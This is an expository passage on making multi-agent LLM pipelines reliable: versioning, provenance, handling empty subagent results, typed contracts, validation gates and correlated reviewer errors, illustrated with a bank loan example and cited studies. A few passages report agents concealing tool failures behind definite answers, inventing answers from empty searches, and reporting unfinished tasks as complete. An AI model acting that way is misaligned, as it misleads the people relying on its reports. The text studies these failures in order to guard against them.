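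Checking version numbers on each save prevents the lost update. Suppose both agents open version 7 and A saves first, creating version 8. When B tries to save changes based on version 7, the system rejects them and B has to reopen the file. B lowers the assets in version 8 and saves version 9, which has both corrections. The calculator should record that it used version 8, so that a program can detect that the ratio is out of date.

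Saving only the changed cell would also have kept both corrections here. But it wouldn't protect a ratio that an agent had calculated from one cell and stored in another.

Contradictory entries can also remain in a memory side by side. Margalit and colleagues tested this on MemClaw, their own commercial memory service, by writing pairs of conflicting statements. When the service accepted both, it marked the older one as outdated in all 90 cases, usually within about six seconds. But a filter for near-duplicates rejected 206 of the 400 writes before the service could compare them. Such a filter treats two sentences that differ only in the name of a region as almost identical, although the tests' repetitive wording also contributed to the rejections. If the rejected sentence is the correction, the old error stays. A rule that keeps the newest entry can also introduce errors, because a mistaken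 "correction" will replace a true entry.

### Tracing and undoing the damage

Limiting which agents can read and write an entry keeps an error from reaching every agent, but only if the limits work on every route to the data. In the MemClaw tests, a low-privilege agent could fetch another group's entry if it knew the entry's identifier, because the service checked only that the agent and the entry belonged to the same customer. The company fixed this the next day, and the service then refused all 36 repeat attempts. Access limits also can't protect agents that legitimately need the bad entry.

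For those, the system needs provenance. MemClaw traced all 50 test chains of four entries back to their origin and identified the right author each time, taking about 0.3 seconds per step. But the test program had already labelled each entry with the one it came from, so the test showed that the service keeps these links and left open whether agents would create them. Xie and colleagues' lineage graph creates such links automatically for claims in messages.

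Mazhar and colleagues also logged which earlier outputs each new output depended on. This can identify what a bad entry may have affected, even if the path of the run never changed. But a log of what an agent read doesn't show which entries it used, so if every agent reads the whole workspace, everything written after the bad entry will appear to depend on it. The log is more useful when agents read only the entries they need.

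Researchers have paid less attention to repair. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found that most of the research is about storing and retrieving information, not governing or recovering it. They describe rollback, which restores an earlier state, as the rarest capability.

Restoring last week's copy of the whole file removes the bad entry, but also any good work done since then. If the bank has a record of dependencies, it can instead repair only what depended on the 440 million.

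| Item | Repair |
|---|---|
| Liabilities, 440 million | Correct to 400 million from the accounts |
| Equity, 60 million | Recompute as 100 million |
| Ratio, 7.3 | Recompute as 4.0 |
| Verdict of a breach | Withdraw |
| Number of employees | Keep, because it doesn't depend on the liabilities |
| Site visit cancelled after the verdict | Decide again |
| Letter telling the borrower about the breach | Send a correction |

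The recomputation has to follow dependency order, since a new verdict based on the old ratio would still be wrong. It can stop wherever the result stays the same. If the bad figure had been 404 million, the ratio would have changed from 4.2 to 4.0, but the verdict and everything after it could have been kept.

The last two rows are the easiest to miss. A cancelled visit may leave no entry to recompute, so the record has to include decisions as well as values. Restoring a file also can't recall a letter that has already been sent, so Ding and colleagues argue that outside actions should remain traceable to the stored information that led to them.

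The bank also has to restart any running agent that read the old figure, or send it the correction. Otherwise, that agent may write 440 million back into the file after the repair.

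## When a subagent returns nothing, or only part of the answer

A missing result can mislead an orchestrator as badly as a wrong one. Other agents can compare a wrong figure stored by a subagent with the accounts, but when a subagent returns nothing, the orchestrator may not be able to tell from the reply whether the search failed or there was nothing to find.

### Five results that are easy to confuse

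Suppose the bank's orchestrator asks a subagent to search court records for lawsuits against the borrower. The table lists five possible outcomes and the sentence each could produce in the final report.

| What happened | What the orchestrator receives | What the report may state |
|---|---|---|
| The subagent crashed | An error or an empty reply | "We found no lawsuits." |
| The subagent ran out of time | Nothing yet | "The review raised no legal concerns." |
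| It searched all the records and found none | An empty list | "The borrower faces no lawsuits." |
| The court's website refused access | An empty list | "The borrower faces no lawsuits." |
| The website showed only the first 5 of 12 cases | A list of five lawsuits | "The borrower faces five lawsuits." |

A subagent returns the same empty list whether its search was completed and found nothing or was refused, but only a completed search justifies reporting that there were no matches. A required status field, with values such as "searched, none found" and "could not search", would distinguish the two cases.

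*Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) cites studies in which agents treated an empty response as data, and in which an explicit error flag stopped them from inventing answers. But a tool can only raise that flag if it can detect its own failure. A search engine usually returns its closest matches even if none of them contains the answer, so it has no failure to flag.

A model can also return nothing when it is unsure. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite often did this in the multi-agent tests of *MAESTRO* (2026). Empty answers made up 16% of all failures in those tests, and wrong answers from runs that showed no error made up 75%.

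Partial results are harder to notice than empty ones because they look complete. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) describes office tools that return at most five search results, a limit stated in their documentation. When a search returned five calendar events, the model treated them as the full list and based its answer on them.

Timeouts are common in large teams. *ArcticSwarm* (2026) reports on a GPT-5 research team that assigned 9,016 tasks to subagents searching the live web. Of these, 7.0% ended in an error and 5.5% were still running when the orchestrator gave its final answer. Each question involved several tasks, so these losses affected 36% of the questions. Only 5% of the errors came from the agents, and most of the others came from outside providers. The team answered 64% of questions correctly when a task had failed and 52% when one was still running. But the unfinished tasks tended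 to belong to harder questions, so these scores don't show how much the missing results reduced accuracy.

### Blocked pages that nobody reported

*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) measured how delegation affects a simple kind of web research. Each request was for several unrelated facts, such as the publication years of five books, the ages of Nobel laureates, the economic growth of four countries or the launch years of four products. Some facts dated from 2021 or earlier, so the models might have been able to supply them without searching. Others dated from 2025 or 2026, after the models' training data ended.

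The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-30B. In the single-agent version, the model searched the web and opened pages itself. In the delegated versions, an orchestrator without web access sent tasks to fresh copies of the same model and saw only their final answers. The orchestrator had to delegate every item under forced delegation, but could answer from memory under optional delegation.

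| Setup | Older facts correct | Recent facts correct | Correct after a blocked page |
|---|---|---|---|
| No web access | 53% | 1% | – |
| Single agent | 77% | 75% | 73% |
| Forced delegation | 77% | 66% | 54% |
| Optional delegation | 74% | 64% | 52% |

The last column covers items for which a website refused access with a 403 ("Forbidden") error. The error occurred on 13% of the single agent's page visits and 17% to 20% of the subagents'. A single agent sees the error and can try another source, but an orchestrator learns of it only if the subagent reports it.

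In one run, the orchestrator told a subagent to get a growth rate from the World Bank's website, which blocked automated visitors. The subagent didn't report that it couldn't open the page, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that failed for the same reason.

Delegation lowered scores by about 20 percentage points on items with a blocked page, compared with 9 to 11 points on recent facts overall. This fits the idea that unreported errors make recovery harder, but the researchers didn't choose which pages were blocked, and some models opened far more pages than others. GPT-5's scores fell the most with delegation, so if it also tried to open many of the blocked pages, its larger drop would account for part of the gap.

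Stojanovska and colleagues ran a more direct test with two models on the recent growth rates. They told subagents to report the address of every page they couldn't open.

| Model and setup | Before | With failure reports | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, optional delegation | 43% | 51% | 89% |
| GPT-5, forced delegation | 35% | 44% | 89% |
| GPT-OSS, optional delegation | 70% | 62% | 77% |
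| GPT-OSS, forced delegation | 73% | 64% | 77% |

GPT-5 recovered about a sixth of the gap, and GPT-OSS got worse. Each condition had only 30 requests, and the original scores had margins of error of roughly 7 to 10 points, so chance could explain much of either change. Still, the results give little reason to expect the instruction alone to help much. This may be because reporting a blocked page doesn't supply another source. The orchestrator still has to choose one and send a new subagent, which starts with no memory of the previous attempts.

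Failure reports also don't help when no agent recognizes the failure. A GPT-5 orchestrator had to find the publication year of *The Calamity Club*, a 2026 novel, but asked its subagent about a film with that title. The subagent guessed 1913, even though its search results included evidence of the novel three times, and the orchestrator gave that year as its final answer. When GPT-5 delegated questions about recent books and added a description such as "film" or "song", the description was right only 4% to 6% of the time.

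### Overruling a subagent from memory

An orchestrator can also reject a good answer. A GPT-OSS subagent correctly reported that the novel *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016. The orchestrator put the year at 2022 and concluded, "Subagent is wrong." Its instructions described the subagent as a specialist in factual questions, but it received only the answer, without the supporting pages. It also had no web access, so it had little besides its own memory to check the answer against.

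Stojanovska and colleagues used a language model to count how often orchestrators questioned or rejected an answer. They also recorded how often orchestrators delegated the same task again.

| Orchestrator's reaction | Older facts | Recent facts |
|---|---|---|
| Questions or rejects an answer | 2.6% | 3.2% |
| Questions or rejects a correct answer | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Delegates the task again | 6.6% | 8.6% |
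| Delegates again after a correct answer | 6.4% | 8.8% |

Orchestrators therefore rarely disagreed openly with a correct answer, and much more often accepted a wrong one. If a quarter to a third of the subagents' answers were wrong, as the final scores suggest, orchestrators questioned only about one wrong answer in ten. The count may miss some doubts, because it relies on what orchestrators wrote immediately after receiving the answers, and sometimes they wrote nothing.

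Orchestrators repeated tasks more often than they openly disagreed, especially GPT-5, which repeated up to 54% of tasks in one set. But they repeated tasks about as often after correct answers as they did overall, so they don't seem to have been detecting errors. As with the loan team's second gatherer, a repeat is most useful if it draws on a different source.

An orchestrator can also answer from memory instead of calling a subagent. When delegation was optional, orchestrators answered 21% of items themselves. GPT-OSS gave 2021 as the year of *The Room on Rue Amélie* and named the wrong author. When it had to delegate the question, it got the correct year, 2018.

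Requiring the orchestrator to always accept the subagent's answer would stop it from overruling the subagent, but would also let through more of the subagent's mistakes, such as a date for another book with the same title. Having the subagent return the sentence it relied on and the page's address would probably work better, because the orchestrator could then compare the evidence with what it remembers. Stojanovska and colleagues suggest finding ways to pass on evidence selectively, because sending the subagent's whole history would lengthen the context that the orchestrator is meant to keep short. They didn't test such a method.

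Agents also fail to pass on evidence in teams without an orchestrator. Among 3,211 failed debates, Pitre and colleagues found 300 in which agents ignored or failed to share a relevant result, and only 14 in which they misread one.

### A field name that never reached the programmer

Information can also be lost on its way to a subagent. In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) had models build AI agents for simulated businesses. In the researchers' own setup, an orchestrator interviewed the customer and delegated the programming to a subagent that had access only to its written instructions and the workspace files.

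One task was to build a program that checks documents for policy violations. The documents would arrive in a field called "file_data". The orchestrator had this information, but in one build with Claude Opus 4.8, it described the document text to the subagent only as "whatever is in the input". The subagent wrote code that looked for fields called "content", "data" or "b64", so the finished program never read the document. Such a program could return an empty list of violations, as if the document were clean.

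In 292 builds by seven models, the orchestrator failed to pass on this field name 29 times (9.9%). Only three of the seven tasks involved attached files, and in those tasks the rate was 23% (29 of 126). The policy task, whose specification had no separate section on the program's inputs, accounted for 24 of the 29 failures.

The true rate of lost information must be higher. The audit counted a loss only if the name appeared in none of the orchestrator's instructions, so if the orchestrator first mentioned it after the subagent had written the code, the audit classified the error as the subagent's. The audit also covered only the names of input and output fields, which a program can search for. A missing business rule or customer's answer can be harder to detect.

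Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 each kept the field name in all 18 builds, while GPT-OSS-120B lost it in 8 of 18. On the policy task, builds without the name scored 0.18 on average, and builds with it scored 0.44. Weaker models lost the name more often, so their other weaknesses probably explain part of that gap.

Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 read the attachments correctly in all 54 builds when they worked in their makers' own coding tools, where the agent that wrote the code could also read the specification. Srivastava and colleagues plan to give their subagents the specification as a file, so that the field name no longer depends on the orchestrator's summary.

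### A forecast from an empty search

A later stage may turn an empty result into a definite answer because its job is to produce one. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) gave five team designs 100 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. All the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6. They could see the market's past prices, but the researchers had disabled web search, so every search returned an empty result with a note that the tool was off.

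One question was whether the Bills, an American football team, would win by more than 7.5 points. The market put the chance at 50.2%, and four of the five designs answered 50%. The fifth, a pipeline of a researcher, an analyst and a forecaster working in sequence, answered 25%. The Bills won by more than 7.5 points. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov found that the analysis behind the 25% forecast contained no real evidence. They argue that the forecaster couldn't easily decline to commit once the earlier stages had written something that looked like analysis.

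The case illustrates how this can happen, but it is weak evidence that pipelines are generally overconfident. A single outcome can't show that 25% was a bad estimate, and the other designs may have copied the market price. The researchers also chose this question because the designs disagreed sharply on it. Across all the questions, the pipeline had the lowest average squared error of the five designs (0.153), and its probabilities best matched how often events happened.

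The experiment's own software also turned some failures into numbers. In 6 of the 500 runs, a temporary error left no forecast, so the software recorded 50%. The main results exclude these six runs. In an ordinary report, a reader couldn't tell this 50% from a real forecast of 50%.

### Retry, reassign, continue or stop

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov recommend deciding in advance what a system should do when an agent fails, because designers usually leave this implicit. An orchestrator has four main choices.

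| Choice | When it makes sense | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | The cause is probably temporary | Repeating a permanent failure or an action that already succeeded |
| Reassign | Another agent has a different source or tool | Meeting the same obstacle again |
| Continue with a stated gap | The conclusion holds without the missing result | Losing the warning in a later summary |
| Stop | The missing result could change the conclusion | Discarding work that is still useful |

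Retries work best against random failures. If a server randomly fails 10% of the time, three attempts in a row will all fail only once in 1,000 cases (0.1³). But if a website blocks automated visitors, all three attempts will fail.

Retrying is riskier for actions than for searches. If a subagent books a delivery and receives no confirmation, the booking may still have gone through. A note that a language model wrote for the experiments in *Lessons from Luck* (2026) sensibly recommends treating the result as unknown and looking for an existing booking before trying again.

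Sometimes an agent can do the missing work another way. In *OrchestraBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 recovered from every tool failure in an arithmetic task by doing the calculation itself. When the same kind of failure occurred in a loan-approval task, it finished correctly in only 70% of runs.

Developers also have to limit how long agents keep trying. In *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System* (2025), Anthropic describes a lead agent that directs subagents working in parallel. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the company's admission that early versions kept "scouring the web endlessly for nonexistent sources". Those agents didn't accept that there was nothing to find, which is the opposite problem to an orchestrator that accepts any empty list. Anthropic recommends such teams for work that divides into parallel parts and warns against them when the parts depend heavily on each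 other. In parallel work, one subagent's failure is also less likely to spoil the other results.

If the system continues, its answer has to mention the gap. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) distinguishes an agent that gives a substitute answer and discloses the technical failure from one that gives a definite answer and hides it. *AgentAbstain* (2026) similarly allows an agent to return partial work after a tool fails if it labels what it couldn't verify, but not to use a workaround and present the result as complete. The final check should therefore confirm that every part arrived, to avoid the incomplete verification that MAST records.

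### Five lenders and one missing figure

Suppose the borrower has assets of 500 million, and all its liabilities are debts to five lenders. The bank's orchestrator sends one subagent to find the debt to each lender. The loan still allows liabilities of up to five times equity, so the borrower is in breach if its debts exceed about 417 million (417 / (500 − 417) ≈ 5).

Four subagents return a figure and the fifth fails, even after a retry. The bank knows the size of the fifth lender's credit line, which limits how much debt could be missing. The table shows three possible cases, with amounts in millions.

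| Debt found | Most that could be missing | Possible ratio | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 360 | 40 | 2.6 to 4.0 | Continue and report no breach |
| 360 | 80 | 2.6 to 7.3 | Try another source, or stop without a verdict |
| 420 | 40 | 5.25 to 11.5 | Continue and report a breach |

An orchestrator that adds up the four figures treats the missing debt as zero. With 360 million found, it would report a comfortable ratio of 2.6 whether the credit line was 40 million or 80 million. With the larger line, the borrower could be well over the limit.

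With the smaller line, the orchestrator can report that the borrower is within its limit, that it couldn't confirm the fifth debt, and that the ratio is at most 4.0. These findings depend on the 40 million being correct and up to date, so the verdict may no longer hold if the lender has since raised the line.

The decision would be different if the fifth subagent's job had been to find an exchange rate for converting the other four debts. The orchestrator couldn't add up the debts without that rate, so it would have to stop the calculation, but it could still keep other work, such as a finished summary of the borrower's management. *Dittany* (2026) likewise notes that a failed run can contain useful work outside the chain of steps that the failure affected.

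The possible ratios also show whether another attempt is worthwhile. If 420 million of debt has already been found, the borrower is in breach whatever it owes the fifth lender, so the bank doesn't need the missing figure. But the verdict does depend on that figure when 360 million has been found and up to 80 million is missing, and the bank should then be willing to pay for another search or call the lender.

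## Checks and typed contracts between stages

An orchestrator can handle a missing figure only if the reply marks it as missing. A *typed contract* can require this because it specifies, in machine-checkable form, what a stage may receive and must return. A *validation gate* between two stages checks each output against the contract, then passes it on, rejects it or sends it back. ConsistencyGate did this for facts entering a memory, and the same method works for any handoff.

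### Five checks on one pipeline

Suppose the loan team works as a pipeline again, and the gatherer now copies equity from the accounts as well as assets and liabilities. The bank adds five checks after the gatherer, starting with the one that uses the fewest resources. Each check in the table catches the error that the previous one missed.

| Check | Error it catches | Error that passes |
|---|---|---|
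| Format | The record has no liabilities field | The liabilities field contains "see note 12" |
| Types and ranges | "See note 12" is not a number | Liabilities are 440 million instead of 400 million |
| Relations between fields | 500 − 440 doesn't equal the printed equity of 100 | All three figures come from last year's column (480, 360 and 120) |
| Agreement with the source | This year's column has different figures | The loan agreement also counts a guarantee of 25 million, which appears only in a note |
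| Review by a model | The guarantee is missing | The reviewer misreads a clause in the same way as the gatherer |

The guarantee raises liabilities to 425 million and the ratio to 5.7, which is a breach. Ordinary code can do the first four checks if the accounts are machine-readable. The last one requires interpreting the loan agreement, so the bank uses a model that can read both documents.

*PYTHALAB-MERA* (2026) describes a similar sequence of checks for generated code. The checks start with syntax, end with the program's behaviour, and stop at the first failure. An optional model judge can reject code that passed every check, but it can't approve code that failed one. Under the same rule, a persuasive review could not get a loan record approved if its figures didn't add up.

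How well a correct format predicts correct content depends on the task. In *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows*, Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues (2026) ran five business tasks on GPT-4o-mini and used a program to score the content of outputs that had the right format. The program flagged errors in 54% of the records extracted from documents (642 of 1,194) and 61% of the answers about company policy, but in only 16% of the database queries and 1% of the summaries. It flagged any output that scored below 0.99, so one wrong field could be enough, and nobody had confirmed the flagged errors by hand.

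### Preconditions, postconditions and invariants

Software engineers have used contracts between parts of a program for decades. Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, presented them as a way to make software more reliable, meaning both correct and robust. The tutorial for Eiffel, the programming language he designed, compares them to a contract between a homeowner and a telephone company, in which each side's obligation benefits the other.

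A *precondition* is what the caller must ensure before requesting a service. A *postcondition* is what the service must deliver if the precondition held. An *invariant* is a condition that must be true before and after every operation.

Trinity College Dublin's *Design by Contract* illustrates preconditions and postconditions with a square root. The precondition is that the input *x* is at least 0, and the postcondition is that the result multiplied by itself equals *x*. This postcondition would fail for many inputs on a real computer, which has to round results such as the square root of 2. Practical contracts therefore need a tolerance, as does a check on the loan ratio.

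Contract checks also help locate a fault. If the calculator receives a record without liabilities, the fault occurred at an earlier stage. If it receives a valid record and returns the wrong ratio, the calculator is at fault.

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) points out that design by contract assumes the same input always produces the same output. An agent, however, can meet its contract in one run and break it in the next. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) therefore define compliance as a probability and separate *hard* constraints from *soft* ones. An agent satisfies its contract if it has a probability of at least *p* of never breaking a hard constraint, and a probability of at least *p* of recovering from every serious soft violation within *k* steps. Sending customer data outside the bank could break a hard constraint, while a missing page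 number could be a soft violation that the agent has two steps to fix.

A constraint's reliability also depends on what enforces it. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) distinguishes three levels of enforcement. The bank could apply any of them to a rule that the gatherer must not edit the accounts. At the *prompt-only* level, the bank tells the gatherer not to edit them, and the rule fails whenever the model makes a mistake. At the *code-checked* level, a program rejects the edit, and the rule fails only if the program has a bug. At the *capability-bound* level, the gatherer has read-only access, so it can't make the edit.

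### A contract for the gatherer

The bank's contract for the gatherer could look like this.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Precondition | The accounts are readable and cover the requested year |
| Status | "Found", "not in the accounts" or "could not read" |
| Amounts | Assets, liabilities and equity in millions if the status is "found", otherwise empty. Assets and liabilities are at least 0. |
| Source | The file, page, row and column of each amount |
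| Confidence | The probability, from 0 to 1, that each amount is right, plus any open question |
| Postcondition | If the status is "found", each amount matches its source, and assets minus liabilities equal equity to within 1 million |
| Invariant | The accounts file doesn't change |

The status field keeps the calculator from counting an unreadable page as zero debt. The gate uses the source field to look up each amount. The confidence field is the hardest to enforce, because a program can check that 0.9 lies between 0 and 1 but not that the evidence justifies 90% confidence.

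The calculator's precondition is that the status is "found" and the gatherer's postcondition holds. If either condition fails, the record goes to the orchestrator, which can retry, reassign the work, continue or stop.

MetaGPT is an early example of structured handoffs between agents. Its agents pass on standard documents, such as product requirements and a system design, instead of conversing freely. This makes information easier to find, but a document can follow the format and still contain a false requirement. In Jia and colleagues' tests, planted hallucinations reduced MetaGPT's successes by more than half.

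*Handoff Debt* (2026) compared ways of handing an unfinished coding task to another agent. When the handoff came after the first test result, agents given structured notes solved more tasks than agents given prose summaries, by 1.4 to 5.4 percentage points across all three pairs of models. Each condition had 75 runs, so the smallest of these differences is a single task. Agents given the full record of the earlier agent's work did slightly better still, but that record was much longer.

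Fixed fields can also preserve an instruction to stop. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) describes how handoffs can turn a firm restriction into a caveat or an optional check. "Don't send the report until the lawyers approve it" might become "the lawyers have some concerns". If approval is a required field, a program can block the report until the field is filled.

A contract is only useful if both stages have the same one. The orchestrator that lost a field name in Srivastava and colleagues' tests was instructed to give clear descriptions and relevant context, but not to copy the interface word for word. Ordinary code could attach the contract to every call.

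### Gates in front of an airline's database

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested gates on simulated customer service for an airline. The agent's tools carried out any well-formed request, even if the airline's policy forbade it. In 78% of the failures, the database ended up wrong even though no tool had reported an error.

The researchers added four gates, written in ordinary code, that read the database before each change and rejected any forbidden change, giving a reason. With GPT-4o-mini, the success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A second set of runs, three times as large, gave almost the same gain. The share of tasks that the agent solved in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%.

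The gates themselves varied widely in quality. The table compares their rejections with the benchmark's reference solutions.

| Gate | Correct rejections | False rejections |
|---|---|---|
| The fare rules allow the cancellation | 161 | 0 |
| The agent has read the record it wants to change | 70 | 20 |
| The baggage change follows the allowance | 2 | 40 |
| The number of passengers stays the same | 9 | 0 |

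Reddy and colleagues credit nearly all of the gain to the cancellation gate, but their own removal test doesn't fully support this. Removing that gate from a set of five lowered success by only 2 points, while removing any one of the others raised it by 3 to 6 points. Whether or not they are right, the bank should count false rejections for each gate separately, since the overall result can be good even when one gate is bad.

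The gates also helped a stronger model, GPT-5.2, whose success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, though the researchers ran that test only once. On retail tasks, where the tools already enforced most of the rules, the success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8%. Much of the drop came from a bug that blocked valid second attempts.

Where no simple rule exists, a model can check the results. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) had the agent's own model review the last few messages of each finished retail task, without access to the database. It rejected 61% of the wrong results (83 of 137) and 17% of the correct ones (16 of 92), for less than one cent per task. The share of runs that ended with an accepted wrong result fell from 57% to 21%. But about four in ten of the results that passed the review were still wrong, because most results were wrong before it.

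### False rejections and retries

A strict interface can stop a system that would otherwise have worked. *MASLab* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) examined the failures of AgentVerse, a multi-agent system that has to list its team members in an exact format, when it ran on the older Qwen-2.5-14B model. Format errors made up 52.9% of its failures on the MMLU-Pro benchmark and 57.4% on MATH, and the runs with these errors never produced a final answer.

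Strict checks can also wrongly reject finished work. With a larger model, AgentVerse scored 79.0% on MATH when a language model compared its answers with the correct ones, but 25.6% under a strict text-matching rule. Language-model scoring agreed with human judgement more than 98% of the time, compared with 65% for the best text-matching rule, so most of the answers the strict rule rejected were probably right.

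Range checks can fail in the same way. A rule that equity must be at least 0 would reject every borrower whose liabilities exceed its assets, and those are the borrowers the bank most needs to know about. The gatherer's contract therefore sets no minimum for equity.

False rejections require extra attempts even when they do no other harm. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) notes that if each attempt has an independent chance *s* of acceptance and the system retries until one passes, it needs an average of 1/*s* attempts. In the table, a stage is right 95% of the time, each check catches 80% of errors, and the false rejection rate is 17%, taken from the retail review.

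| Checks that an output must pass | Chance of acceptance | Average attempts | Accepted outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, with no false rejections | 96% | 1.04 | 1.0% |
| One, with 17% false rejections | 80% | 1.25 | 1.3% |
| Three independent checks, each with 17% | 54% | 1.84 | 0.07% |

Three independent checks nearly eliminate wrong outputs but almost double the work. If the bank allows only three attempts per record, about one record in ten will fail on all three (0.46³ ≈ 0.10), and nearly all the rejected attempts will have been correct.

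Real retries help less than this because the attempts aren't independent. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) cites a coding system that solved 76.1% of its tasks at the first attempt and 81.2% within three. Independent attempts would have solved 98.6% (1 − 0.239³). The paper attributes the gap to failed attempts, which stay in the model's context and mislead it. But another system, which started afresh each time, solved only 49.5% within five attempts, where independence predicts 86.7%. Some tasks are hard on every attempt, which could explain much of the gap in both cases.

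Some rejections can't lead to a better result. In a small pilot for *VReAct* (2026), a model judge rejected all five plans because they didn't guarantee what a later search would find. No plan can guarantee that, so rewriting them couldn't help. One of the airline tasks failed in all five runs because the agent kept getting the same rejection instead of finding a permitted alternative. In a small test by Shapiro and colleagues, allowing retries raised the average number of model calls from 1 to as much as 2.2 in three of six setups, without producing more valid outputs. A gate should therefore specify what has to change, and send the record to the orchestrator or a person after a fixed number of attempts.

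Checks also add delay, especially if each stage has to wait for a model's review. Xie and colleagues' strict claim tracking, for example, took more than twice as long as self-review. Gates written in ordinary code, like the airline's, need no extra model calls.

### Three checks with the same blind spot

If three checks each catch 80% of errors and their misses are independent, 0.8% of errors pass all three (0.2³ = 0.008). If all three miss the same errors, 20% pass, the same as with one check.

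Partial overlap already does considerable damage. For two checks that each miss a share *m* of errors, with a correlation φ between their misses, the share that passes both is

*m*² + φ*m*(1 − *m*)

With *m* = 0.2, this gives 4% if the misses are independent and about 10% if φ is 0.39. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that average correlation between the errors of nine models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither.

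Kohli converts the correlation into an effective number of independent votes. For *k* judges, it is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

Nine judges are therefore equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and three are equivalent to about 1.7. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, almost the same as its best member alone (71.8%). All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. Some of the 51 may be matters of interpretation, since the correct label was the majority view of 100 people who often disagreed. But a test in which judges chose the better of two answers gave a similar result, with nine judges equivalent to about two independent ones.

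In Hossain, Yousefi and Lim's *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the average correlation was lower, at 0.21, and ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Errors overlapped more among the most accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more overlap among accurate models, as well as among those with the same developer or architecture. Better reviewers may therefore make fewer mistakes but be more likely to make the same ones.

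Two agents' failures are more closely linked when both agents use the same model. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed its work to another, and code judged whether each agent had met its contract. When both agents used the same Mistral model, both failed in 90% of the runs in which at least one did. The shared model probably contributed, because using a different model for the second agent weakened the link significantly, but some of the joint failures could also come from the first agent's error spreading to the second. Choosing the second model from another company brought no significant further benefit.

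A check that works in a different way can help more than another model. In Singh and Pawar's financial pipeline, GPT-4o missed 28.0% of the planted errors in the researcher's output and the number matcher missed 8.1%. If their misses were independent, about 2.3% of the errors would get past both (0.280 × 0.081), which matches the observed rate. However, the matcher had the correct figures to compare with, and a deployed system would need a reliable source instead. Different methods can also make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that models built specifically for grading made many of the same errors as general language models.

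### Limiting what a missed error can reach

Some errors will pass every check, so a system also needs to limit what they can affect. A *circuit breaker* stops sending requests to a component that keeps failing. After a pause, it usually allows a test request and resumes normal traffic if that succeeds. In *ContinuityBench* (2026), many language model sessions moved to a backup provider at once, and their retries used up its request limit. Waiting longer after each failure, with some random variation, spreads out the retries.

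A circuit breaker can also react to suspicious output. In a data-processing system from *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026), a stage that loses 30% of a table's rows triggers a warning, and a loss of 90% counts as critical. The bank could stop its pipeline at the critical level. But neither threshold would catch a single liability of 440 million in a table with the expected number of rows.

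*Isolation* limits the damage from errors like that one. If the writer can draft letters but not send them, a false breach can't reach the borrower without another step. Resources need limits too, because one agent stuck in a retry loop can use up the whole team's budget. *Agent Contracts* (2026) proposes deducting delegated budgets from the delegating agent's own, so an orchestrator with 100,000 tokens can't allocate 60,000 to each of two subagents.

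*Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) combines isolation with a record of which agents used which data. Each agent can pass on only part of its own permissions to its subagents. After an alert, the system uses the record to block the faulty agent and those that relied on its output, while the others carry on. In the main tests, which included a physical smart home, it blocked every faulty action after an alert. The built-in controls of two existing frameworks either contained at most a third of the faults or kept at most 16% of the work without redoing it. Airlock kept 68 to 96 percentage points more of the healthy work, but it can't undo actions taken before the alert, so it depends on a check that detects the error.

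*Staged commits* delay those actions. Agents prepare changes on a copy, and a program checks them before the system applies them to the live data. The retail review by Zhang, Xu and Chen could reject a result, but refunds and cancellations that the agent had already made stayed in place.

*Do Not Restart* (2026) tested staged commits in tasks that a cheap model started and a stronger one finished. The checks intervened 124 times, always before the first live change. But an audit found that the list of changes the tasks still required contained only 62 of 68. Later checks blocked four of the six omissions, and the other two led the system to report unfinished tasks as complete. Checking proposed changes can't reveal missing ones, so the final check has to start from the original request.

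For the loan, the system would keep the verdict, the cancellation of the site visit and the letter to the borrower as drafts until the figures had passed every check. If the gate then showed that liabilities were 400 million, not 440 million, the bank could discard all three drafts, and the borrower would not receive a false notice of breach.

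## Voting on every step of a million-step task

A system can attempt each step several times and pass on only the answer that wins a vote, instead of checking a single output with a gate. This keeps an occasional error from reaching the next step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that used this method to solve a puzzle of more than a million moves.

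### One move per model call

The task is the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom, has to move from the first of three pegs to the third. Only one disk can move at a time, and no disk may rest on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *D* disks has 2^*D* − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575 moves.

Cognizant, where most of MAKER's creators work, reports in *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) that leading reasoning models failed completely beyond about eight disks (255 moves). *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) found that models failed on long sequences even when they had an explicit rule for every move. Those failures were consistent with an accumulation of small random errors, the kind that voting can remove.

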